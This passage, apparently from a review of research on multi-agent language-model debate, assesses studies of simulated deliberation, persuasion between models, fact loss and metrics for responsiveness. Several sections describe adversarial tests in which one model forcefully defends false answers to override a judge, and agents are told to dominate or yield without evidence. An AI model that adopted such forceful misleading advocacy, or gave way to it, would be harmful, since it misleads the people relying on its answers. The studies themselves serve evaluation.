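| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
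| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The panel recommended finishing the reactors, but all six groups of agents ended with a majority for halting construction. Information also moved most of the agents the wrong way. Debate brought the final result closer to the panel's than monologue did in only two of the six models, and by less than 3 points.

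Where two groups of real respondents clearly differed, the models correctly identified the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons, a task they had failed in the policy surveys. Party membership, which the earlier personas lacked, may have helped. But the average error for a group was still 10 to 32 points.

Memorised history doesn't explain the results. All six models had memorised the panel's recommendation, yet their agents ended on the other side. When Jang and colleagues gave the plant a fictional name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel. Telling agents their respondent's real first answer brought the final figures closer, mostly because agents took whichever side the prompt gave them. When that side conflicted with the agent's own view after reading the summaries, the agent ended on the assigned side at least 88 percent of the time.

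The real panel's overall result changed by only 0.1 points during its three-day final session, so a stable result alone doesn't show that a group of agents has failed to deliberate.

Many panel members also changed their answers, even though the panel's percentage stayed stable. The undecided share fell from 35.8 percent at the start to 3.3 percent at the end, so support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent of the whole panel, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 percent. Individual citizens may also have switched sides in opposite directions, as the agents did. With GPT-6-sol, the overall figure moved 3 points during the debate, while 14 percent of agents changed their answers. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can make the same count for the panel.

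The agents' session was also much more limited than the real one. They had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three short turns, with no experts to question. This procedure did not reproduce the panel's result, but the comparison can't show whether the missing parts of the event or the models themselves were responsible.

### Finding arguments without simulating a public

Jang and colleagues conclude that such debates should not replace a real public, but they leave open the more modest use of finding arguments for people to consider. For example, a planner could run many debates about closing a main street and collect the objections, without treating the final vote as a forecast. The agents would not need to hold stable opinions or persuade one another for this to be useful.

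In the policy debates, a GPT-6-sol agent gave on average 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides. These counts don't show whether the debate itself helped, since an agent that keeps talking alone might also find new reasons.

Jang and colleagues could not check whether the agents' arguments matched those of real Koreans, because the surveys recorded which options people chose but not why. Personas that gave nearly identical survey answers within each demographic group could easily miss the concerns of an unusual resident. A useful test would compare the agents' arguments with those from a real assembly on the same question, and count the objections the agents missed and the relevant ones only the agents raised.

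## From short persuasion tests to longer dialogue

The simulated Korean citizens each spoke only three times, and many experiments on persuasion between language models are even shorter. In the shortest, an agent reads one message and answers once. Researchers can run thousands of such tests and isolate the effect of one feature of a message, such as its length. But they can't learn from these tests what happens when someone challenges an agent repeatedly, or whether its new view lasts.

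### One message and one answer

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) have two agents argue for different answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One agent receives the correct answer and explains it neutrally. The other receives a false answer and defends it forcefully, without admitting any doubt. A judge running on the same model reads both arguments, picks one and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. Neither debater can reply to the other.

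The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. A confidence-weighted version counts confident mistakes more heavily:

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if the judge picks the false answer to question $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its confidence. Agarwal and Khanna calculate $c_i$ by multiplying the judge's stated confidence by the probability the model gives to its preferred answer. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.736. If a judge gets three questions right with confidence 0.5 each and one wrong with confidence 0.9, its override rate is 25 percent, but its weighted rate is 0.9/2.4, or 37.5 percent.

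The five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, made the fewest confident mistakes when both advocates were limited to about 90 to 120 words. The experiment can't show that forceful language caused the mistakes, because the false answer was always worded forcefully and the true one neutrally. The judges also never answered the questions alone, so the experiment can't show whether the debate changed their answers. Some may have favored the misconception already, although most of the models did worse on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on its trick questions, which counts against that explanation.

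Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, did record the agent's stance before trying to persuade it. They took exam questions that an agent had answered correctly, showed it one message arguing for a wrong answer, and asked again. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the agent adopts that wrong answer. For models that can write out their reasoning before answering, they could include this reasoning in the message or leave it out.

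Visible reasoning made agents more persuasive, raising the persuasion rate by 21 points on average. Agents that reasoned before answering were also harder to persuade, by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and 10.4 points when it was visible. To find out why visible reasoning was persuasive, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text:

| Text added to the persuader's message | Persuasion rate |
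|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced most of the gain that real reasoning did, which is strong evidence that length alone can persuade these agents. But the agents also responded to content. Adding another model's reasoning, which did not match the rest of the message and may even have supported a different answer, made the message less persuasive than adding nothing.

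Every message about an exam question argued for a wrong answer, so an agent that ignored all arguments would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't distinguish agents that judge arguments well from agents that ignore them. Zhao and colleagues also found agents easier to persuade on matters of opinion, but there an agent that supported or opposed a claim only had to move to neutral, while on exam questions it had to abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

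### Three rounds with a simulated client

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as persuaders in short conversations. Most of the cases come from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The rest involve psychological counselling or everyday requests, such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 plays the client, using a persona the persuader can't see. The client speaks first, and the two then alternate for three rounds. DeepSeek-v3.2 also judges each conversation, using nine-point scales to rate its quality and its effect on the client.

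In the opinion debates, GPT-5.1 scored 8.1 for quality and 6.1 for effect, while Qwen3-8B scored 6.9 and 3.5. Access to the client's persona raised the ten models' effect scores by an average of 18 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that a good argument is often not enough to persuade a particular person.

The effect score is the judge's impression of the conversation, not a change in the client's reported opinion from before to after. The judge seems reliable when it reads real discussions. Given one successful and one unsuccessful attempt from the forum, it would score the successful one higher about 96 percent of the time. The simulated client is less reliable. When it wrote the final reply in place of the real person, that figure fell to 67 percent, where guessing would give 50. In a small study with five people and 50 conversations, the effect scores for real people and for clients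 simulating them correlated at only 0.45.

Han and colleagues also extended the opinion debates to six rounds with five of the models. The stronger persuaders kept gaining, while the weaker ones levelled off sooner. Smaller models sometimes repeated similar arguments, but this did not always lower their effect scores. A persuader could therefore score well without answering the client's latest objection.

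### Recording belief after every message

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how real people's beliefs change during a conversation in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side, usually in four messages, and participants gave a new rating after each one. People who discussed a decision from their own lives exchanged between two and ten messages.

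The ratings fell into two patterns: in 44 conversations they barely changed, and in the other 40 they shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back. A test with only one message would have measured the second group near its peak shift and overestimated the final change. The two groups differ mainly in how much the ratings changed overall, so Moore and colleagues want more data before drawing finer distinctions. Asking for a rating after every message may also have affected the answers.

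They also tested whether language models can stand in for people in such experiments. One persuader gave no reasons and only repeated that the claim was true or false. It changed the beliefs of simulated people created with an ordinary prompt more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, GPT-5 moved a simulated person's belief from 0.027 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repetition moved it to 0.92.

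Moore and colleagues then built a simulated person that keeps explicit probabilities for a set of related beliefs and updates them after each message. Repetition changed its beliefs less than GPT-5's arguments did. This finding is a reason for caution about Ψ-Bench, whose clients are also prompted models, though with more detailed personas. None of the ten persuaders that Han and colleagues tested was limited to repeating its conclusion, so their results can't show whether the clients would resist a persuader that was.

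| Test | Who might be persuaded | Length | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Khanna | A judge model with no earlier stance | One message from each side | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | A model with a recorded first answer | One message | None |
| Ψ-Bench | A model playing a person | Three rounds, or six in the extension | None |
| Moore and colleagues | Real people | Usually four messages, at most ten | None after the closing survey |

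### What a short test leaves out

The agent that opposes closing a main street because shops need deliveries may answer a peer's first objection well but give way when the peer repeats it for the fourth time without any new reason. *Jagged Judges* (2026) sets out a test for this, in which a model faces the same kind of pressure for ten turns in a row. One version uses a persuader that reads the whole conversation and adapts its approach.

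Suppose the agent concedes in round two that vans could deliver before 10 a.m., but in round five raises the delivery problem again as though nobody had answered it. The concession would then have had no lasting effect on its argument. A test that ends with the agent's first reply would record only the concession.

Persuaders can concede too, and someone who looks only at the target's final answer would miss this and might conclude that the persuader argued badly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tracked how often language models abandoned a position they were told to defend. One puzzle asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and models assigned the false answer, day 5, conceded 54 percent of the time. Across all the questions, about a fifth of concessions came in the model's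 first message, before the other person had challenged it.

Short tests also give each advocate all the information it needs to make its case. In an assembly, one resident may know how many cars use the street and another may know what happened to shops in a similar town. Neither can judge the plan well until they share what they know, which takes at least a few exchanges.

It is also unclear what would count as lasting change in an agent. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for weeks. A debating agent's new stance, by contrast, may last only as long as something in its prompt supports it. An experimenter could test this by removing the persuasive message some rounds later, keeping the rest of the conversation, and then asking the question again.

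### Talking on after agreement

Longer debates create problems of their own. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three Llama 3.1 70B agents discuss problems from ten tasks for seven rounds. After each round, the agents voted on a solution, and the experimenters compared it with a reference answer. The study calls a decline in the solution "problem drift" and measures it with the change in score from one round to the next:

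$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y) - M(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y)$$

Here $\hat{y}^{(r)}$ is the group's solution after round $r$, $y$ is the reference answer, and $M$ is a score from 0 to 1. A debate has drifted if these changes add up to less than zero. For instance, if a translation scores 0.90, 0.93 and 0.88 in three successive rounds, the changes are +0.03 and −0.05. Their sum, −0.02, is the last score minus the first.

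The table shows the percentage of debates that ended with a better or worse solution than they had after the first round, for six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 26.5 | 69.5 |
| Translation | 13.2 | 69.9 |
| Following detailed instructions | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| Hard exam questions | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Ethics questions | 5.7 | 8.2 |

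The high figures for writing tasks include very small losses, often from minor rewording. On multiple-choice questions, drift was rarer but more serious, because it meant replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The share of drifted debates that later recovered ranged from 9 percent in translation to 45 percent in ethics.

To find the causes, Becker and colleagues asked eight experts to label 170 excerpts from debates that had drifted. An excerpt could have more than one label:

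| Problem | Excerpts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | 60 | 35% |
| Low-quality feedback | 45 | 26% |
| Lack of clarity | 43 | 25% |
| Failure to follow the task | 35 | 21% |
| Gap in knowledge | 28 | 16% |
| Logical error | 28 | 16% |
| Poor engagement with others | 25 | 15% |
| Language error | 23 | 14% |
| None of these | 29 | 17% |
| Other | 8 | 5% |

These labels describe what accompanied drift more than what caused it. As Becker and colleagues acknowledge, repetition alone can't make a solution worse, because an agent has to change it. They suggest that agents with nothing new to say start proposing small, harmful edits. But the experts read only the round in which the solution got worse and the one before it. They read no excerpts from debates that stayed on course, which may have been just as repetitive.

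In 99 percent of cases, the agents also first agreed within two rounds, long before the seventh, but the program kept them talking. Most of the experiment therefore shows what happens when agents must continue after reaching agreement. It provides much less evidence about agents that still disagree and have objections to answer.

The agents could also read only the previous round and the solution the group had chosen in it, so they could lose the original reason for a solution and remove something important while trying to improve it. Chance may also explain some of the drift. On the hard exam questions, 49 debates drifted on average. Adding an agent that gave feedback on the discussion reduced this to about 40, but simply rerunning the round in which the solution got worse reduced it to about 36.

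### Three rounds or seven

*The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) compared three-round and seven-round debates on 362 topics from the same Reddit forum that Han and colleagues used. Both debaters ran on Llama 3.2 3B, one as an "evidence-driven analyst" and the other as a "values-focused ethicist", and a neutral moderator supervised them.

Reza measured agreement by turning each agent's final statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how similar the two lists were. The highest possible score is 1. The average was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza interprets this as a tendency towards consensus that grows stronger with longer discussion.

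The difference of 0.012 is small, and similarity between statements is a poor measure of agreement. Two statements about the same topic can be similar even if one supports a proposal and the other opposes it. Reza's own example of a debate that became polarized, on whether film critics care more about ideology than quality, ended with a similarity score of 0.770. The debaters were also not told to take opposite sides, so some may have agreed from the start. The safest conclusion is that four more rounds made little difference to how similar the agents' statements were.

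Studies of accuracy also find little benefit from extra rounds. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as debates grew longer, while adding agents generally helped. *L-MAD* (2026) reports a gradual decline on legal questions. It proposes that agents criticize valid reasoning too much and talk one another into a worse answer.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) appears to show a much larger loss. Its debates could stop early, and 37 percent lasted five rounds or more. Its figures imply that about 90 percent of the debates that ended after one round reached the right answer, compared with 45 percent of the longer ones. But agents are more likely to agree immediately on easy questions, so the longer debates probably contained more of the hard ones. In the same study, debates of more than one round produced 61 percent of all correct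 answers.

### Facts that disappear from the discussion

An agent can keep the same answer while losing the information that supported it. *The Deliberative Illusion* measures this loss with a framework called DelibTrace. A program breaks the background to a moral dilemma or news story into short factual statements, 12 to 16 per case on average. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue. It divides the facts into four overlapping sets and gives each agent one set and an initial answer of yes or no. The agents state their views and discuss them for three rounds, and GPT-5 checks which facts appear in each new statement.

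The table shows the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned, when every agent could read all the others' statements.

| Model | Dilemmas, round 1 | Dilemmas, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 46.5 | 65.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.2 | 78.3 | 92.4 | 71.5 |

Before the discussion, the agents had mentioned nearly all of these facts. GPT-4.1's losses reached 72 percent on news stories when each agent heard only from a few neighbours, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost at most 38 percent in any arrangement. GPT-4.1 may have lost more simply because it writes more briefly. In a separate test, its summaries of news articles averaged 87 words, compared with 146 for Gemini and 133 for Qwen.

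GPT-4.1 agents that revised their views of news stories three times without reading anyone else's lost 19 percent of the critical facts, compared with 68 percent in the discussion, so repeated rewriting does not explain most of the loss. But agents in the discussion also had to fit their response to several peers' statements into one paragraph. Replacing those statements with filler text of the same length would help separate the effect of the peers' arguments from the effect of having more text to condense.

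*The Deliberative Illusion* also reports how many of its own facts each agent kept, and these losses are larger, at 61 to 85 percent of critical facts. However, this measure lowers an agent's score when it adds facts from its peers. It divides the number of assigned facts an agent still mentions by the number of different facts it was assigned or now mentions, so an agent that keeps all five of its facts and adds three from its peers scores 5/8. Using other agents' evidence is part of good deliberation, so the figures for the whole group are more informative.

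One of the dilemmas shows both effects. A woman has reminded her boyfriend several times to renew his passport before a holiday they have paid for, and she plans to say nothing more and travel alone if he forgets. One agent started with six facts, but by the third round its statement contained only two of them, plus one from its peers. General remarks about support, accountability and healthy boundaries had replaced the other details, and the agent's objection to the woman's plan had weakened.

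### What falling stance entropy shows

As the GPT-4.1 agents lost facts, they also moved towards the same answer. *The Deliberative Illusion* measures this with stance entropy, a number for how evenly a group is spread over the possible stances:

$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log p(\theta)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the share of agents that take stance $\theta$. With natural logarithms, the entropy for six agents is 0.69 if they split three to three, 0.45 if they split five to one, and 0 if they all agree. Average entropy fell with each round for both dilemmas and news stories.

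A fall in entropy can't show why the agents agreed, because entropy would fall in the same way if one agent had persuaded the others with an excellent argument. Agreement also doesn't seem to cause the loss of facts. When the prompt told agents to be stubborn, their stances stayed much more diverse, but they lost facts at nearly the same rate.

Mixing models may not help much either. After three rounds, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 percent of the critical facts in the news stories. *The Deliberative Illusion* concludes that diversity slows the loss. But groups using only one of the three models kept 56 percent on average, so much of the apparent benefit could come from replacing some GPT-4.1 agents with models that keep more facts.

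The lost facts can affect the final judgment. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, groups ended with the wrong answer 19.2 percent of the time on dilemmas where people nearly all agreed and one model with the full story answered correctly. The paper attributes these errors to facts lost during discussion, but the agents began with partial information and assigned stances, so a vote before the discussion might also have gone wrong. Showing that the discussion caused the errors would require comparing the final answers with such a vote.

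### Are the facts lost or only unspoken?

A fact missing from the agents' latest statements might still be in the transcript and influence their answers. Similarly, if a resident has told an assembly that 8,000 cars use the main street every day, others can rely on that figure without repeating it.

This objection is reasonable for debates in which agents keep the whole conversation. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, each agent keeps its history through all three rounds of answers, so counting the facts in its last message would underestimate the information it could still use.

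In DelibTrace, agents are unlikely to be leaving facts out merely because repetition seems unnecessary. After the opening statements, an agent's prompt contains the question, its own previous view and the other participants' views, but not its original list of facts. Once nobody repeats a fact, the agents can no longer read it. The prompt also tells them to keep their known facts and the details of the event as far as possible.

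The loss is real in this experiment, but the design helped cause it. The agents work from summaries of summaries, so a detail that drops out once is hard to recover. *The Deliberative Illusion* suggests a shared record of the evidence as one remedy. Rerunning the debates with such a record, or with the full transcript, would show how much of the loss comes from memory. Experimenters could then ask agents about particular facts at the end, or change a fact in the record and check whether the agents' answers change.

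*The Deliberative Illusion* acknowledges that some omissions are harmless, since a good summary leaves things out. But GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after three rounds would seriously mislead a reader in 65 percent of dilemmas and 58 percent of news stories. This suggests that many of the omissions mattered, although the figures depend on one model's judgment of what is misleading.

### Beyond ten rounds, and beyond twenty turns

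Very few studies of debating agents go past ten rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) and Hu and colleagues' comparison of debate with voting both go up to ten. Performance in the memory-masking study fluctuated as rounds were added, partly because the models' responses became too long and their reasoning failed. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents can learn from up to 150 rounds, but these consist of three rounds on each of 50 questions, and the agents remember only the last ten interactions.

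Tests of ordinary conversations between users and assistants are also mostly short. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for conversations or long texts, of which only its own fully meets the standard of more than twenty turns. That benchmark tests whether a model remembers and updates what a user has told it. Deliberation also requires this skill, but nobody in these conversations is trying to change anyone's mind.

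The best evidence about longer arguments comes from people talking to a model. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people to consider 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some debated GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side. These participants had to talk for at least ten minutes and send at least five messages. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view.

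GPT-4o's stance changed more than people's opinions did. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by 0.87 points on average after an ordinary chat, barely more than the 0.75 points in the control group. GPT-4o's stance changed by 1.19 points, usually towards neutral, and by 1.48 points when its prompt contained personal information about the participant. It shifted after about 40 percent of messages with a logical argument, and about as often after personal stories and emotional appeals. A personal story can be a relevant reason, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o responded badly. But Jiang and colleagues did not test what happened when people simply repeated their view, which would have shown how much the reasons mattered.

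People and GPT-4o both changed their stances less often as the conversations went on. From turn 21 onwards, they mostly kept their stances, with occasional shifts even in the longest conversations, where people had 25 turns. This is weak evidence about conversations of that length, because few are likely to have lasted so long. In a sample of 25 conversations, the model averaged about nine turns. People who continued past twenty turns may also have been unusually interested in the topic or unusually determined to win.

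Jiang and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the chat. Even in a long debate between agents, a stance that stays the same for twenty turns may reflect inertia. An experimenter could test for this by introducing a relevant new fact late in the debate, such as the results of a survey of shops in a town that had closed its main street.

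## Measuring responsiveness and procedural coherence

To add a new fact late in a debate or hide the peers' messages, researchers have to run the debate again. If they have only a transcript, they need measures they can calculate from the agents' messages and reported stances. Some measure responsiveness, the degree to which an agent's turns and changes of stance depend on what others said. Others measure procedural coherence, or how well a dialogue follows the rules of argument. In a coherent dialogue, participants answer questions, defend or withdraw challenged claims, and stand by what they have accepted.

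An agent can be responsive without being coherent, for example if it drops its view at every objection and takes it up again a turn later. An agent that meets every challenge with another reason for the same view is coherent, but it might have given the same reasons whatever its peers said.

### Scores based on changes of stance

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes four scores for debates in which agents represent different perspectives and should have equal influence. After each round, every agent reports a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A language-model judge rates the reasoning in each agent's new message from 0 to 1, given the question and the debate so far.

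Engagement is the average size of the agents' changes of stance, weighted by these ratings:

$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,|x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}|$$

Here $A$ is the number of agents, $T$ the number of rounds, $x_a^t$ the stance of agent $a$ in round $t$, and $q_a^t$ its reasoning score. Suppose three agents discuss whether a town's main street should stay open to cars:

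| Agent | Old stance | New stance | Reasoning score | Others' old average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| Resident | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cyclist | −2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The shopkeeper and the cyclist each move by one point and the resident stays put, so engagement is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 1}{3} = 0.5$$

An agent counts as responsive in a round if it moves closer to the average stance that the others held in the previous round, written $\mu_{-a}^{t-1}$:

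$$|x_a^t - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}| < |x_a^{t-1} - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}|$$

The shopkeeper's distance from the others falls from 3.5 to 2.5 and the cyclist's from 2.5 to 1.5, so both count. They would count just the same if they had merely given in. Pitre and colleagues say they also weight these moves by reasoning quality, but their printed formula includes only the yes-or-no test of whether the distance fell.

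The score for influence asymmetry is meant to detect domination by one agent. An agent earns credit whenever another agent moves closer to its previous stance, and the credit equals the reasoning score of the agent that moved. In the example, the shopkeeper earns 0.6, the cyclist 0.9 and the resident 1.5. Dividing by the total of 3 gives shares $p_a$ of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the asymmetry is

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log A}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

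This measure is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. Here it is 0.06. The resident gets half the credit, although the shopkeeper and the cyclist may have persuaded each other. An agent in the middle gains credit whenever the others become more moderate, even if it contributed nothing useful.

Balance measures whether a group comes together gradually. Let $C_{\text{total}}$ be the fall in the standard deviation of the agents' stances over the whole debate, $C_{\max}$ the largest fall in a single round, and $V$ the number of times the group switches between converging and diverging:

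$$\text{Balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}} + \varepsilon}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right)$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Balance is 0.75 if the standard deviation falls from 1.6 to 0 in four equal steps, and 0 if it falls to 0 in one step and stays there. Sudden agreement can be a sign of conformity, but a decisive fact could also settle a disagreement in one round. A group in which no agent changes its position scores 1, the same as an ideally gradual debate.

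### What the formulas reward

Engagement and responsiveness both reward changes in stance, so an agent that considers an objection and answers it well but keeps its stance scores zero. Pitre and colleagues justify this by requiring "meaningful belief change" in a good debate, which is stricter than Chambers's requirement that participants be willing to revise their preferences.

The responsiveness score also depends on the direction of the move. An agent gets no credit for being persuaded by a lone dissenter if that takes it away from the group's average. The version for multiple-choice questions counts an agent as responsive if it switches to an answer with more support among its peers than its old one. An agent can therefore get credit for adopting a wrong answer and none for correcting one. Suppose three of five agents wrongly choose A and two correctly choose B. An agent that switches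 from B to A gets credit, because three of its peers chose A and only one chose B. An agent that switches from A to B gets none, because its four peers are evenly split.

An agent can also score well without reading anything its peers wrote. Jang and colleagues' simulated Koreans started in evenly split rooms, and many changed sides even when they wrote monologues without seeing their peers' turns. In such a room, the first agent to switch always joins the side that most of the others are on, so the formula would count it as responsive to them. On the five-point scale, an agent that starts at 2, the top of the scale, can only move down, which usually brings it closer to the others, so random changes in its answers would also raise the score. Researchers could remove much of this error by calculating the same score for a control group that sees no peers' turns and subtracting it.

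Only the judge's reasoning scores could distinguish an agent persuaded by a good argument from one that gave in. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) reviews known weaknesses of such judges, including a preference for long answers and sensitivity to prompt wording. It also compares a judge's scores with the probabilities that debating agents assigned to their own words. In these debates, one agent argued for a grade on a piece of student writing and another criticised the first agent's reasoning.

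The agents' confidence matched the judge's scores about twice as closely for the agent making the case as for the critic. Confidence was also a better indicator of serious reasoning failures in the agent making the case, with a score of 0.80 compared with 0.63 for the critic, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence therefore gives less independent support to the judge's scores for the critic's replies, which matter most in a debate. The judge may still be right about those replies, since a model can be confident in bad reasoning.

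### Broken debates and human preferences

Pitre and colleagues tested their scores on debates of up to five rounds among GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemini-1.5-Pro agents. Some agents represented groups that researchers had interviewed about city planning in Miami. Others played politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Tim Scott. A third set answered 100 exam questions.

The researchers checked whether each score detected the problem it was meant to detect by telling GPT-4o agents in the political debates to misbehave in particular ways. The table shows the percentage by which each score fell compared with ordinary debates.

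| Behaviour | Engagement | Responsiveness | Even influence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changing position | 81 | 18 | 5 | 22 |
| Ignoring the others | 21 | 79 | 7 | 19 |
| Agreeing without evidence | 64 | 31 | 42 | 38 |
| One agent dominating | 26 | 34 | 83 | 29 |
| Flipping back and forth | 58 | 52 | 11 | 55 |
| Agreeing too early | 33 | 27 | 24 | 76 |

Each score fell most in the debates designed to lower it. This partly follows from the formulas, since agents that hardly change position must score low on a measure of how much they change. The debates in which agents agreed without evidence are a more useful test. Responsiveness fell by only 31 percent in these debates, so agents that gave way without good reasons still kept most of the usual score.

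When agents were supposed to keep their positions, responsiveness fell by only 18 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas, because an agent that keeps its position can't move closer to any other agent's. The score that Pitre and colleagues calculated may differ from the one they describe.

They also asked people to read pairs of debates on planning and politics and choose the better deliberation. The average of the four scores favoured the debate people chose 70 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the topic and the models. A language model judging the debates directly agreed with people 56 to 63 percent of the time. Whether the agents reached consensus predicted people's choices 51 to 57 percent of the time, little better than chance.

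With 60 pairs per topic, the scores' lead over the model judge is at most about eight pairs. The instructions also favored the scores, because they told people to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are largely what the scores are supposed to measure. And people reading a transcript can't tell whether an agent would have changed its stance without its peers.

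The exam questions provide a more objective test of the scores. When most agents started with a wrong answer, groups with high scores ended with the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for groups with low scores. This suggests that the scores capture something useful. But a wrong majority usually recovers only if some agents change their answers, and the engagement measure counts those changes, so part of the difference comes from how the scores are calculated. Comparing groups in which the same number of agents switched answers would show whether the scores help predict recovery beyond that.

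Accuracy rose as scores went from low to moderate, but for several measures it levelled off or fell as scores went higher. Training agents to maximise these scores could make them change their minds too readily.

### Does the reply address what was said?

*Point of Order*, which trained models on transcripts of real civic meetings, uses a simpler measure. GPT-5 scores whether simulated speakers respond appropriately to questions and requests.

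To check GPT-5's labels, the researchers showed three crowdworkers 50 questions, each with the turn that followed it. With "unsure" answers excluded, GPT-5 agreed with 77 percent of individual judgments and 80 percent of majority judgments. How good this is depends on how many of the replies addressed the question, because if 80 percent did, a judge that always said yes would match the majority judgments equally often.

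Training on the transcripts raised the rate of appropriate responses from about 47 to 80 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, but lowered it from 83 to 66 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Real officials sometimes leave questions unanswered, so a model that imitates them more closely could score worse. The simulation may also lower the scores, because agents speak in a fixed rotation and can read only about the last 750 words. A question may drop out of the prompt before the agent it was meant for gets a turn.

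This measure would detect agents that talk past one another. But an agent can politely answer every question without considering whether any answer should change its own view. The crowdworkers could also count a mere acknowledgment as addressing the question.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) measures how often agents respond to each other with the peer-reference rate, the share of turns that mention another agent together with the word "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". The measure needs no judge, so anyone with the transcript can reproduce the number exactly. However, it counts "I agree with Agent B" even if the agent adds nothing, and it misses replies without this wording, such as "Vans can still deliver before 10 a.m." in answer to a shopkeeper's objection about deliveries.

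Agents can also refer to one another often without agreeing more. In debates about how events would affect inflation, agents that could read the earlier turns of the current round referred to one another most often. But their forecasts converged less than those of agents in a protocol that silenced the lowest-rated participant in the second round. Silencing a participant may have contributed to both differences, because it removed a speaker who could have referred to others or made a different forecast.

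*Beyond Answer Sharing* uses a more demanding rubric, in which a judge model rates each reply from 1 to 10 for the precision of its rebuttal, its use of evidence and its new content. An agent that changes its position should identify the error it has corrected, and one that keeps its position should rebut the particular criticism. Unlike the scores based on movement, this rubric can give a high rating to an agent that keeps its position for a good reason. Its emphasis on corrected errors makes it better suited to questions with a right answer than to disputes about values, where an agent may change its position because its priorities have changed, without having corrected an error.

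### Rules for a coherent argument

Researchers have no settled measure of procedural coherence. *Point of Order* tests one part of it by checking whether a simulated official's vote fits what the official said earlier. GPT-5 again does the scoring, and its labels matched the majority human judgment 71 percent of the time. However, the test may record an inconsistency when a good argument changes an official's mind shortly before the vote. A better measure would distinguish contradicting an earlier claim from openly withdrawing it.

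Formal dialogue systems make this distinction. They treat a conversation as a game with rules about which moves each participant may make. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), a review of such systems, a persuasion dialogue is one that starts from a conflict of opinion, with each side trying to win the other over. The main moves are as follows:

| Move | Meaning | Usual replies |
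|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | Assert that *p* is true | Ask why, claim the opposite, or concede *p* |
| Why *p*? | Ask for reasons for *p* | Give a reason, or retract *p* |
| *p* since *q* | Give *q* as a reason for *p* | Ask why *q* is true, or concede *q* |
| Concede *p* | Accept *p* | None needed |
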